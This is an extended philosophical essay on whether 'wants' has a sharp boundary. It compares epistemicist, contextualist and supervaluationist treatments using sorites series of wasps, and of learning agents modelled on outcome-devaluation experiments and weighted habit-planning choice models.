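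For a proper sorites series, we have to assume that everything else that matters changes along with the count. Wasp 0 finds a way round any obstacle and stops when the cricket is inside the burrow. Wasp 40 responds to each cue with one fixed movement, and would go through the whole routine even if the burrow had no chamber for the cricket. Each wasp is slightly less adaptable than the one before. We also assume that wasp 0 wants to get the cricket inside and wasp 40 does not, though some people would doubt one of these verdicts.

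The argument then uses forty conditionals, from "if wasp 0 wants to get the cricket inside, so does wasp 1" to "if wasp 39 does, so does wasp 40", and concludes that wasp 40 also wants to get the cricket inside.

### One false premise

Epistemicists keep both verdicts and all of ordinary logic, including bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. "Wasp 13 wants to get the cricket inside" is therefore true or false, even if we hesitate over it. Since the wasps are ordered by adaptability, those that want the cricket inside come before those that don't. Suppose wasp 12 is the last that wants it. Then "if wasp 12 wants it, so does wasp 13" is false, because its first part is true and its second part is false. The other 39 conditionals are true. The argument is valid but unsound, because one premise is false.

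The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus (third century BC) as a holder of this view. Its best-known modern defence is *Vagueness* (1994), by the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, who holds that there is a grain of sand whose removal makes a heap no longer a heap, though we can't know which grain.

Roy Sorensen, an American epistemicist, thinks the line-drawing form of the argument is reason enough to believe in boundaries. The verdicts on wasps 0 and 40 imply that some step makes a difference, and he finds it hard to see why most philosophers resist so short an argument. He also argues that the idea of a word with limited sensitivity, where large changes can affect whether the word applies but sufficiently small ones never can, is incoherent. The change from wasp 0 to wasp 40 consists of forty small changes, so Sorensen would say that if the whole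 change affects whether "wants" applies, at least one of the forty must too.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, explains why people resist the idea of a hidden line. We picture the edge of a vague word as blurred, like the edge of a shadow. Blurred shadows exist, so it should be possible to describe a blurred edge coherently, but an epistemicist has to say that the picture is entirely wrong. In a chapter with the same title, Wright rejects Sorensen's argument about limited sensitivity and proposes that two people can give opposite verdicts on a borderline case without either being at fault. Two naturalists might know everything about wasp 13 and still disagree about whether she wants the cricket inside. Wright can allow that neither has made a mistake, while an epistemicist must say that one of them is wrong, even if nobody can ever find out which.

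A third category between wanting and not wanting, such as Dennett's "sorta", would only replace one line with two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness makes the same point about any buffer zone between the true and the false.

Williamson also argues directly for bivalence, using two principles that sound trivial. "Wasp 13 wants it" is true if and only if wasp 13 wants it, and false if and only if wasp 13 doesn't want it. Suppose the statement is neither true nor false. Since it isn't true, wasp 13 doesn't want it. Since it isn't false, it is not the case that wasp 13 doesn't want it. These conclusions contradict each other, so the statement must be either true or false. Opponents can reject one of the two principles or interpret "not" more weakly, and Wright also disputes the argument. But they have to give up something that looks obvious, just as epistemicists give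 up the claim that one repetition more or less never matters.

### Why nobody could find the line

Wright says that epistemicists must explain why there is an exact boundary and why we can't find it. Williamson's answer to both starts from the claim that the boundary of "wants" depends on everything speakers are disposed to say, across all the cases they might meet. If two communities in the same surroundings used the word in exactly the same way, its boundary would be in the same place for both. But nobody could survey all that use, and nobody knows the rule by which it determines a boundary. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the sorites, we couldn't recognise the rule even if someone showed it to us, because the only test would be whether it gave the right boundary.

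This doesn't yet explain why a careful person couldn't judge wasp 12 correctly. Williamson answers that a correct judgment isn't always knowledge. If you look round a crowded stadium and say that there are 20,143 people in it, you may be right, but only by luck, because your eyesight isn't good enough to tell 20,143 people from 20,142. Knowledge requires a margin for error. In its simplest form, this principle is that we can know that a vague word applies to a thing only if it also applies to anything slightly different from that thing.

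Suppose again that wasp 12 is the last that wants the cricket inside, and that our margin is 3 repetitions. We can know that a wasp wants this only if the wasp three places later does too. We can know that a wasp doesn't want this only if the wasp three places earlier doesn't either.

| Wasps | Do they want the cricket inside? | Can we know? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 to 12 | Yes | No |
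| 13 to 15 | No | No |
| 16 to 40 | No | Yes |

Someone who says that wasp 11 wants the cricket to be inside is right, but only by luck. The numbers 12 and 3 are invented, and if epistemicism is true, nobody could know the real ones.

We can apply the same principle to our own knowledge. To know that we know that a wasp wants the cricket inside, we need a second margin of 3, which leaves only wasps 0 to 6. A third margin leaves wasps 0 to 3, a fourth leaves only wasp 0, and a fifth leaves none. So we can't tell exactly where our knowledge ends. Epistemicists use this to explain higher-order vagueness, the lack of a clear boundary between clear and borderline cases. Williamson accepts that, as a result, people can know something without knowing that they know it.

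Ray (2004), in *Williamson's master argument on vagueness*, argues that Williamson's margins for error fail to explain our ignorance and that he relies on a crucial assumption without justifying it. Wright thinks the explanation covers too little, because it gives no plausible account of our ignorance throughout a whole borderline region.

Suppose we can't tell, for any wasp from 5 to 30, whether it wants the cricket inside. A line at 12 with a margin of 3 would explain our ignorance about only six of those wasps. A margin of 18 would include wasp 30, but then we couldn't know that even wasp 0 wants the cricket inside. A line at 17 with a margin of 13 would cover exactly the wasps from 5 to 30, but anyone who knew this could find the hidden line in the middle of the region. An epistemicist can reply that the margin need not be equal on both sides, and that nobody knows exactly where the region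 starts and ends. That avoids the difficulty, but then the principle gives us very little information about how far our ignorance should extend.

### What research could settle

Fabre didn't know a lot of things about real wasps. He couldn't find a convincing reason for the visit and guessed that the wasp might be checking for parasites. Baerends reduced this sort of ignorance by using plaster nests, Teschner by observing how each wasp turned round, and Brockmann by testing wasps with the prey in fifteen different positions. Further research could reduce it more.

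Williamson treats ignorance about where "wants" stops applying as quite different. In his *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he distinguishes two ways a sentence such as "Jack is bald" could be true in one situation and false in another. Jack might have less hair in one of them. Or his head might be exactly the same in both, while people use "bald" very slightly differently and so apply a slightly different standard. Williamson holds that vagueness prevents knowledge because of this second possibility. The difference in standard is too small for speakers to notice, but it is enough to make a true sentence false.

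The margin of 3 therefore reflects how easily the line could have fallen elsewhere if people had spoken a little differently, not a limit on how well we can count a wasp's visits. Even if biologists mapped every connection in wasp 13's nervous system and could predict everything she does, they couldn't say whether she wants the cricket inside, because the errors they need to rule out concern the word "wants". Their own understanding of the word wouldn't help either. Williamson (1996), in *Wright on the epistemic conception of vagueness*, says that grasping what we say doesn't show us whether it is true.

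So the hidden line need not correspond to anything hidden inside the wasps. Wasps 12 and 13 may differ only in the ways we already know about, by one repetition and a little adaptability, without a desire switching on between them that no instrument can detect. The line falls between them because of the property the word "want" picks out. If we had used the word slightly differently, it would have picked out a slightly more or less demanding property.

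Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, doubts that this is ignorance. People don't want to say yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full. They are also unwilling to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy, but that is because they lack information. Dorr thinks it natural to say that someone who knew all the relevant facts about the glass still wouldn't want to answer. An epistemicist can insist that such a person must have missed a fact, whether the glass is pretty full. This reply is consistent, but it will persuade few people who don't already believe in the hidden line.

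Williamson (1996), in *What makes it a heap?*, says that much of the resistance to a hidden line comes from the idea that some language has truths that would give us access to all the others. We tend to assume that if we knew every fact about the wasp's nerves and every fact about English usage, we could work out whether she wanted anything. Weatherson (2003), in *Epistemicism, Parasites, and Vague Names*, considers a similar explanation for the case of "rich". Perhaps we find a sharp boundary implausible only because we assume that we could discover it if it existed. If so, we should reconsider. But there is another reason to doubt the boundary, unrelated to whether we could find it.

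### Could our use of "wants" pick out one step?

Nobody decided that "wants" stops applying after twelve repetitions, and no speaker would treat wasp 12 differently from wasp 13. It is hard to see how the way people use the word could put the line there rather than one step earlier or later.

How people use a word can determine a number. Suppose we ask five naturalists to name the last wasp that wants the cricket inside, and they choose wasps 6, 9, 12, 14 and 24. The middle answer is 12, which is also the last wasp that most of them would include. The average is 13. If we count only the wasps they all include, the line comes after wasp 6. Each rule gives an exact line, but nothing the naturalists said favours one rule over the others. Asking more people wouldn't help, because we would still have to choose a rule.

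Williamson replies that he doesn't have to state the rule, because no philosopher who thinks that use determines meaning can say exactly how it does, and it would be unfair to demand this of epistemicists alone. The reply has some force, since anyone who believes in a borderline region has to say how our use fixes its edges, and could face the same five naturalists. But epistemicists have to claim that use selects an exact wasp somewhere, and a philosopher who thinks those edges are also vague does not.

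A sharper version of the objection relies on symmetry. Speakers are as unwilling to say that a borderline wasp wants the cricket inside as to say that she doesn't. If our use of "want" favours neither answer, it seems arbitrary for one of them to be true. Williamson answers that truth and falsity aren't symmetrical, because a statement is false whenever it isn't true. So if our use of the word supports "she wants it" no more than "she doesn't", the statement that she wants it is false.

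This makes falsity the default, but the result seems to depend on which words we happen to have. Suppose English had a simple word, "idle", for creatures that don't want anything, and speakers were just as undecided about applying it to the same wasp. By the same reasoning, "she is idle" and "she wants something" would both be false. Yet every wasp is supposed to either want something or be idle. An epistemicist could say that "idle" takes its meaning from "wants", so the default applies only to "wants", but they would need to argue for that.

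Names cause a different problem, because a rule about falsity doesn't determine which of two slightly different portions of rock "Everest" refers to if our use of the name fits both equally well. John Burgess has argued that Williamson relies on an untenable account of how words get their content. Weatherson finds a mistake in one of Burgess's main examples and offers a replacement example, but thinks Burgess's arguments are largely correct.

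### A line that moves when we look at it

Williamson's theory also doesn't explain why each of the forty conditionals still looks true when we consider it, even if we come to believe that one of them is false. Graff thinks a solution should explain this. Inexact knowledge would explain why we don't know where the line is, but not why we feel sure at each step that the line isn't there.

Graff is a different sort of epistemicist. She keeps bivalence and accepts that there is always a boundary, but she thinks it moves with our interests. A casting agent can truthfully tell an actor with a little hair that he isn't bald when she is casting the role of the completely bald Yul Brynner, and truthfully tell him the next day that he is bald enough to play Mikhail Gorbachev.

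She adds a constraint on where the boundary can go. When two things are very similar and we are thinking about their similarity, a vague word must apply to both or to neither. She explains this by the effort it takes to tell things apart. If a few grains fall off the scoop while you are making coffee, the amounts before and after are the same for your purposes, because replacing the grains would be more trouble than it is worth. In one of her examples, a collector keeps pictures in red pigments in one room and pictures in orange pigments in another. Someone gives the collector a painted spectrum running from red to orange, and the collector decides to cut it in two. If the collector cuts without thinking, she can truly say afterwards that one half is red and the other orange. If she studies the canvas first, she will find no place to cut, because the colours on either side of any line will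 look too similar.

Suppose a naturalist compares wasps 12 and 13. While she has their similarity in mind, either both want the cricket inside or neither does, so the line must be somewhere else, perhaps between wasps 20 and 21. When she compares those two, the line moves again. Each conditional is true while she considers it, but the forty are never all true together. This explains our confidence in each conditional better than Williamson's account does.

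A naturalist might try to challenge the theory by keeping all forty similarities in mind at once, which would leave no place for the line. Graff answers that nobody can actively consider so many pairs. She also thinks that even where every distinction has a drawback, refusing to draw any can be worse, so the boundary falls where the drawback is smallest.

It isn't clear how well Graff's theory fits "wants". She develops it for adjectives that have a scale, such as "tall". To be tall is to have significantly more height than some norm, and what is significant depends on our interests. She admits that nouns such as "heap" would need separate treatment. "Wants" does have a scale, since one dog can want a biscuit more than another, but that scale measures how strong a desire is, not how close a creature comes to having one. We could try saying that a wasp wants the cricket in her burrow if she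 adapts her behaviour to getting it there significantly more than some norm requires.

Whether wasp 13 wants something would then depend partly on the interests of the people discussing her. The line could move without any change inside her, just as a man can stop being the tallest person in a room when somebody else walks in. That seems harmless for "tall" but is harder to accept for "wants", because we usually think that whether an animal wants something is a fact about the animal.

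### If nature draws the line

Some words get part of their meaning from the world. People used "gold" long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, but they could still be wrong about whether a yellow lump was gold, because the word referred to a kind of metal and not to whatever they were inclined to call gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions natural kinds as one way a word's boundary could depend on more than how we use the word, but calls it unlikely that nature provides a boundary for a word like "thin". "Wants" might be closer to "gold" than to "thin".

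Researchers might study the forty-one wasps and find two mechanisms. Wasps 0 to 17 would compare the cricket's position with a stored goal and change their method when the usual one fails. Wasps 18 to 40 would make no such comparison, and their urge to go down the burrow would fade after enough repetitions. If "wants" refers to the first mechanism, the line would fall between wasps 17 and 18. Anyone who had said that wasp 20 wanted the cricket inside would have been wrong, as people are when they mistake fool's gold for gold. Such a line is exact, or nearly so, and researchers can find it. Someone who follows Dretske in tying wanting to learning from consequences might also hope to find one.

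This would answer the sorites argument without positing an unknowable boundary. Wasps 17 and 18 behave almost identically but differ greatly in the respect that turns out to matter, so once we know their mechanisms, the tolerance premise no longer seems plausible for that step.

The researchers might, however, find one mechanism that gradually weakens along the row, or several divisions in different places, such as one for learning and another for pleasure. With several divisions, we would have to ask which one "wants" refers to, and the answer would again depend on how we use the word. Even good natural kind words leave some vagueness. Williamson's example is furze, a spiny shrub, because it is slightly vague when furze first evolved. Finding a natural kind could greatly reduce our uncertainty about the wasps without giving us a perfectly sharp line.

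### The controller in the middle

Suppose we stop adding to the heating controller partway to an animal's full motivational organisation. The machine has a good memory, learns a little from its results and balances several targets, and people who fully understand it disagree about whether it wants anything. On the epistemic view, one side is right, because whether the machine wants something is as definite as whether its heater is on.

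Along any complete route from a simple controller to a dog in which each step takes the system closer to wanting, exactly one conditional is false. The engineer who set every dial can't identify it, but that is no evidence that it doesn't exist. The step argument can't show that the machine wants nothing, because the false conditional may come before the argument reaches the machine. It also can't show that the machine must want something by starting from the dog and working down.

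None of this settles which view of the machine is right. If the machine lies within the margin for error, nobody knows whether it wants anything, and no test will tell us unless "wants" turns out to refer to a natural kind. An owner who thinks this matters would have to decide how to treat the machine without knowing. That may be less worrying than it sounds, because most reasons for treating a machine on one side of the line considerately will apply nearly as strongly to the almost identical machine on the other.

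## A learning agent between habit and planning

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or it may press out of habit. Both kinds of rat press the lever and eat what comes out, so watching them isn't enough to tell them apart. Psychologists distinguish them by making the food unappealing to the rat. A rat that pressed because it wanted the food should then press less, while a rat that pressed out of habit should carry on. This test is called outcome devaluation because it lowers the value of what the action produces.

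On the epistemic view, there is an exact point at which a rat's pressing stops being mere habit and starts to depend on a desire, though nobody can find it. Supervaluationists think our words don't settle where that point is. Devaluation tests illustrate this, because each test can have an exact passing point, but that point differs from test to test.

### Spoiling the food

In the original experiment, published in 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a different food for free. They then made one of the foods unpleasant by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill, around the time they ate it (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). After several rounds, the rats ate less of it. The rats then went back to the lever, which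 no longer produced anything. They pressed significantly less if the food made unpleasant was the one they had worked for than if it was the free one (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011, *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*).

The test depends on the lever producing nothing. If a press delivered a pellet, the rat could taste it, dislike it and learn on the spot to stop. Without pellets, the rat has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) states both requirements explicitly, that the animal must know what its action leads to and that it must judge that result by its present needs. This is close to the account of desire on which wanting and belief together produce action.

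In 1982 Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses with rats that had made 500. After 100 presses, rats pressed less if their food had been devalued. After 500, they pressed just as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. It would be strange to say that any single press turned the action into a habit, so training seems to provide a sorites series.

But the number of rewarded presses is a poor way to order the series. Colwill and Rescorla gave rats a choice between actions that earned different foods, and the rats stayed sensitive to the value of the food despite long training. Klossek and colleagues found something similar in 42 children aged three and four, who touched pictures of butterflies to play cartoon clips. The experimenters showed one cartoon repeatedly until it was dull. Children who had always had both butterflies to choose from then preferred the one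 that played the other cartoon, but children who had seen one butterfly at a time did not.

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reports that rats can form a habit after about 360 rewarded presses if pressing the lever can produce food throughout a long session. When it could produce food only during a 30-second tone, rats were still pressing for the food after about 1,054 rewarded presses. The difference seems to have come from how predictable the food was. A habit formed if every tone brought food, but not if only half of them did. Habits can also fade when rewards become surprising or the surroundings change. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found rats that were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training but not near the beginning or the end.

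The evidence that long training creates habits is much weaker in people than in animals. Tricomi and colleagues reported the effect in people in 2009, comparing one day of training with three. de Wit and colleagues then failed to produce it in five experiments, two of which used Tricomi's task. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports three more failures with a different test, in which pressing began to make the reward less likely. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (2024) therefore overstates the human evidence when it describes the effect as repeatedly replicated in both animals and humans.

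*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests why some people in earlier experiments seemed to have habits. Those experiments devalued a snack by letting people eat it until they were full, but a person who is full may still want to earn snacks for later. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead, and devalued one result by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habits than one day, and most students responded to the change in value. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the change.

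A rat may therefore fail the test because it hasn't yet discovered that the food is unpleasant, rather than because it is pressing out of habit. In several experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, a single illness reduced lever pressing only if the rats had tasted the sugar solution again before the test. Rescorla, however, found a reduction without this second taste.

### A weighted sum of two values

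A model from research on human choice quantifies the mixture of habit and planning. In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues gave 17 people 201 rounds of a two-stage game. In each round, a person first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own usual screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's usual screen otherwise. On either screen, a second choice could win money. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so it helped to keep learning.

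Suppose you choose a symbol, land on the unusual screen and win. If you simply repeat whatever has paid off, you will choose the same symbol again. If you plan, you will switch, because the other symbol is the likelier way back to the screen where you won. The players did some of each. Daw and colleagues explained their choices with a weighted sum:

value of an action = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value

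The planned value comes from working out what the action will lead to and how good that outcome is now. The stored value is a running record of how much reward the action has brought. Each player had a weight w between 0 and 1, and the median was 39 per cent for the planned value and 61 per cent for the stored value. The model may fit rats too, since *Deliberation and Procedural Automation on a Two-Step Task for Rats* (2018) found a similar mixture in seven rats.

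*Using recurrent neural network to estimate irreducible stochasticity in human choice behavior* (2024) sets out how the record changes. For a single action, the rule is

new stored value = old stored value + α × (reward − old stored value)

where α is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a reward of 1 for each press, the stored value rises from 0 to about 0.63 after 100 presses and 0.99 after 500. If we then spoil the food, the planned value of pressing falls to 0 straight away. The stored value stays where it was, because the agent hasn't pressed the lever since.

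This is enough to reproduce Adams's result. Suppose an agent with w = 0.5 can either press or rest, and resting is worth 0.4. After 100 rewarded presses, spoiling the food leaves pressing worth about 0.32, so the agent rests. After 500, spoiling the food still leaves pressing worth about 0.50, so the agent presses. Only the agent's record differs between the two cases, since w stays the same. To fit Bouton's rats, however, we would have to add something about how predictable the reward was.

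### Two tests with different answers

We can give the series a sensible order by holding the training fixed and varying the weight. Imagine 1,001 agents that have all pressed the lever so often that their stored value is 1. They differ only in their weight w, which rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. If we name each agent by its weight, the series runs from agent 0, which acts entirely on its record, to agent 1, which plans everything.

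The phrase in question is "presses because it wants the food", which doesn't mean quite the same as "wants the food". A hungry rat can want its food and still press from habit. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* (2013), rats with an aversion to their pellets pressed the lever as much as other rats but visited the food tray less. To keep such complications out of the series, we can suppose that these agents can pursue food only by pressing the lever, so a desire for food would have to show in their pressing. We can use "wanter" for an agent that presses because it wants the food.

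Once the food is spoiled, pressing has a planned value of 0 and a stored value of 1, so the agent values it at

w × 0 + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − w

If resting is worth r, the agent stops pressing when 1 − w is less than r, or equivalently when its weight w is above 1 − r. In an easy test, where resting is worth 0.4, the agent stops only if w is above 0.6. In a hard test, where resting is worth 0.2, w must be above 0.8.

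| Agent | Value of pressing | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Keeps pressing | Keeps pressing |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Stops | Keeps pressing |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Stops | Stops |

In each test, the agents' behavior switches at a sharp point. In the easy test, agent 0.600 keeps pressing (assuming agents press when the values are equal) and agent 0.601 stops. But an experimenter can move that point by giving the agents a softer place to lie down, so it is hard to believe that wanting begins at either point.

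Results are less clear-cut in real tests. *Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* (2012) uses a version of the model in which people choose the higher-valued option more often, but not always. Pressing then changes gradually instead of switching sharply, and someone has to decide how large a drop counts as passing. The length of the test matters too, because unrewarded presses gradually lower the stored value. With a learning rate of 0.01, agent 0.3 would stop pressing in the easy test after 56 presses.

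Real animals can also adjust one action to a change in a reward's value while failing to adjust another. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a row for sugar solution, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After illness had put the rats off the solution, they cut back on the second action, which came just before the reward, but not on the first.

### True however we draw the line

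Suppose we treat each test as a precisification, one acceptable way of making "presses because it wants the food" exact. This is an assumption, since a test usually gives evidence for something rather than defining it. Then the agents above 0.6 want the food on the easy precisification, and only those above 0.8 do on the hard one.

In *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, Fine (1975) proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. On this view, it is true that agent 0.9 is a wanter and false that agent 0.3 is. Agent 0.7 is a borderline case because the statement that it is a wanter is neither true nor false.

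Fine regards vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. He invents a word for numbers that applies to everything above 15, doesn't apply to anything below 13, and has no rule for the numbers between. Studying 14 more closely wouldn't show whether the word applies to it, though we could decide that it does. If "wants" works like this, we aren't missing any fact about agent 0.7, since we know its weight, its record and everything it will do. We can't say whether it wants anything because the meaning of "wants" includes no rule for its case.

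Even when there is no answer about whether a particular agent is a wanter, many claims about how the cases relate are still true. Fine's example is a blob on the border between pink and red. It is neither true nor false that the blob is pink, and the same goes for red, but it is false that the blob is both, because no acceptable way of drawing the line puts one shade on both sides. Fine calls such links penumbral connections. Pink and small are not linked in this way, so if the blob is also a borderline case of "small", "the blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. The agents do have a penumbral connection. If agent 0.7 is a wanter, so is agent 0.75, because no acceptable line would include the agent that plans less and leave out the one that plans more.

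The statement "agent 0.7 is a wanter or it isn't" is also true. The easy test makes the first half true and the hard test makes the second half true, so the whole statement is true on both tests, though neither half is true on both. This keeps the law of excluded middle (every statement of the form "P or not P" is true) while giving up bivalence. Fine compares the statement to an ambiguous sentence. If John went to the river bank but not to the bank that keeps his money, "John went to the bank" is true in one sense and false in the other, but "John went to the bank or he didn't" is true in both.

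Two tests are too few for the whole series. If they were the only precisifications, it would be true that the first wanter is either agent 0.601 or agent 0.801, and nobody thinks our use of "wants" narrows it down to two agents. So we should also accept tests in which resting is worth anything between 0.2 and 0.4. The first wanter can then be any of the 201 agents from 0.601 to 0.801, depending on the test.

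For each of those agents there is a conditional, "if this agent isn't a wanter, the next one isn't either". Each of the 201 conditionals is true on some tests and false on others, so each is neither true nor false. The tolerance premise, which says that they all hold, is false, because on every test one of them is false. For the same reason, "some agent is the first wanter" is true. But it isn't true of any particular agent that it is the first wanter, because no agent comes first on every test.

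Fine thinks we are tempted to accept the tolerance premise partly because the number at which it fails looks arbitrary. That appearance needn't have anything to do with vagueness, since it also seems arbitrary that one particular straw breaks a camel's back. He adds that we overlook truths of this kind because what makes them true shifts from case to case as we change the line.

Someone could reverse Fine's rule and count a statement as true if at least one precisification makes it true. It would then be true that agent 0.7 is a wanter and also true that it isn't. The Polish logician Stanisław Jaśkowski published a logic of this sort, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a relative of supervaluationism. Fine suspects that the choice between the two may be only verbal, but he thinks his own notion of truth is the one tied to what we can properly assert. We wouldn't usually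 tell someone that agent 0.7 is a wanter just because it passes the easiest acceptable test.

### Has the sharp line come back?

A critic can object that anyone who denies a sharp line is trying to avoid saying "some agent is the first wanter." Epistemicists accept that sentence too, and so far supervaluationists seem to have added only a more complicated account of why it is true.

The reply depends on where the word "true" goes. Compare:

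- It is true that some agent is the first wanter.
- There is some agent of whom it is true that it is the first wanter.

Supervaluationists accept that it is true that some agent marks the boundary, but they deny that there is any particular agent of which this is true. They say the boundary would be sharp only if there were such an agent. In Fine's view, "bald" can have a cut-off without being precise, just as "Herbert is bald or he isn't" can be true without Herbert being a clear case.

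Before a horse race, someone who thinks the future is open might say it is already true that some horse will win, but not yet true of any particular horse that it will. This shows that the two claims can make sense together. The comparison is limited because the race will eventually produce a winner, while nothing that happens to the agents will produce a first wanter unless people decide to use the word "want" differently.

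The drawback of supervaluationism is that a statement of the form "some agent is such-and-such" can be true without being true of any agent. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe, who defended the theory in 2000, accepts this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks we should put up with the oddities because the theory does better overall than its rivals, and that they need no further defence. The encyclopedia calls this a risky strategy. It can't persuade anyone who hasn't compared the alternatives, and it doesn't make the existence claim sound any more natural. But epistemicists defend their hidden line in much the same way, by pointing to what we would lose by giving up ordinary logic.

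The complaint shows that supervaluationism has a strange consequence, but not that it contradicts itself. It also shows that a supervaluationist can say little against a sharp line. "No agent is the first wanter" is false on every precisification, so it is false for a supervaluationist. A supervaluationist who wants to deny that there is a sharp line has to say instead that we could not truly call any of the 1,001 agents the first wanter, even if we knew everything about them.

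### Where definite wanting starts

We need the word "definitely" to say this without talking about truth. An agent is definitely a wanter if it counts as one on every acceptable way of making "wanter" precise. But the word "definitely" interferes with some ordinary ways of reasoning.

On Fine's account, if it is true that agent 0.7 is a wanter, then it is definitely a wanter, since both mean that it passes every test. Suppose that it is a wanter. Then it is definitely one, which is wrong because it fails the hard test, so we seem to have proved that it isn't a wanter. Now suppose that it isn't a wanter. By the same reasoning, it definitely isn't one, which is also wrong because it passes the easy test. We seem to have proved both that it isn't a wanter and that it is.

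Supervaluationists therefore have to restrict proof by contradiction once the language includes "definitely". Williamson considers this a serious drawback, because keeping classical logic was one of the theory's main attractions. But the restriction also blocks the tempting but bad argument that a machine wants nothing because it doesn't definitely want anything. That argument treats a borderline case as a clear one.

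A larger difficulty is that "acceptable" is vague. We allowed tests in which resting is worth between 0.2 and 0.4, but nothing in our use of "wants" determines those limits. Almost every agent would stop pressing if resting were worth 0.99, including one that hardly plans, and every agent would keep pressing if it were worth 0, including the one that plans everything. Both tests seem unacceptable, but it is hard to believe that 0.20 is acceptable and 0.19 isn't.

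If the acceptable range were exactly 0.2 to 0.4, definite wanting would start at agent 0.801, and we would have replaced one sharp line with two, one at each end of the borderline cases. Fine recognises that there can be borderline cases of borderline cases, which is known as higher-order vagueness. If Herbert is a borderline case of a bald man and his friend James has slightly fewer hairs, James may be a borderline case of being borderline.

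We can allow for this by letting the range vary. Suppose a wider range of resting values, from 0.15 to 0.45, is equally acceptable. The definite wanters would then be the agents above 0.85. Agent 0.83 is definitely a wanter on the narrow range but not on the wide one, so it is a borderline case of definite wanting. Agent 0.9 is definitely a wanter on both, so it is definitely a definite wanter.

But we can ask the same question about the ranges. If each new level of "definitely" raises the boundary by another 0.05, it goes from 0.80 to 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. At the fifth level no agent qualifies, not even the one that plans everything. If each rise is instead half the one before, the boundary approaches 0.9 without reaching it. Agent 0.900 is then definitely a wanter at every level, whereas agent 0.899 drops out at the eighth. This again draws a sharp line, between agents that are definitely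 wanters at every level and agents that aren't.

A supervaluationist can say that the size of each rise is also vague and that these calculations are only approximate models. The philosopher Michael Tye, who prefers a logic with three truth values, similarly states his theory in language that is itself vague. This avoids the exact line but makes the theory less clear. We understood "true on every acceptable precisification" because we could point to a set of tests with exact results. If it is vague which tests belong to the set, it is also vague which statements about the agents are true. Williamson argues that truth as supervaluationists define it then lacks some of the properties we expect truth to have, and Keefe has replied to him.

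The philosopher Mark Sainsbury concludes that vague words have no boundaries at all. He compares falling under a vague word to being drawn towards a magnetic pole, rather than to the usual picture of fitting into a pigeonhole. Fine later proposed a different approach from the one he advocated in 1975, treating vagueness as a feature only of a range of cases taken together. On this approach, we could never find what is vague about wanting by looking at agent 0.7 alone.

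### Are theories of desire precisifications?

So far the precisifications have differed only in their numerical cutoffs. Theories of desire differ much more, since some tie wanting to action, some to pleasure and some to reward-based learning. A supervaluationist might hope to treat these theories as precisifications too. A claim would then be true if every theory agreed on it, and cases they disagreed about would be borderline. Philosophers would no longer have to argue about which theory was right.

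This fits some disagreements fairly well. If wanting means having enough of a list of typical features, someone who requires six of them and someone who requires seven can both be using the word acceptably. So can two reward theorists who require slightly different amounts of learning. Neither has made a mistake, just as an experimenter who makes resting worth 0.30 hasn't refuted one who makes it worth 0.35.

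The theories themselves are hard to treat as precisifications, because a precisification has to leave the clear cases alone. On the simplest action-based theory, a thermostat wants the room to be at its set point. If that theory were an acceptable precisification, it would no longer be true that the thermostat wants nothing, and the sorites argument would lose its first premise. A supervaluationist can exclude the theory for that reason, but its defenders are trying to correct our use of the word "want" and may think the ordinary verdict on thermostats is a mistake.

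Treating every theory as a precisification would also destroy many penumbral connections. It seems true that if an animal wants food, it will tend to do what it thinks will get it food. But some reward-based theorists allow desires in creatures that can't act. If their theory counts as a precisification, the statement isn't true on every precisification. As we admit more theories, fewer general truths about wanting remain.

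The theorists may instead be talking about different things. In *The Descent of Preferences*, Spurrett (2018) distinguishes desires from preferences, which rank the actions open to an animal. Preferences needn't be conscious or play any part in reasoning, and Spurrett thinks some insects plausibly have them. On most theories, desires belong to the whole agent, are often conscious, and combine with beliefs to make sense of what the agent does.

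This distinction helps with agent 0. Its stored value represents pressing as worth doing, so it seems to have a preference for pressing. But spoiling the food doesn't change its first press, so there is little reason to say that it presses because it desires food. If one philosopher says that agent 0 wants something and another says that it wants nothing, they may mean different things by "wants". Fine compares an ambiguous word to several pictures laid on top of one another, and a vague word to a single unfinished picture with notes in the margin for completing it. Spurrett's two notions look more like separate pictures, which suggests that "wants" is ambiguous here.

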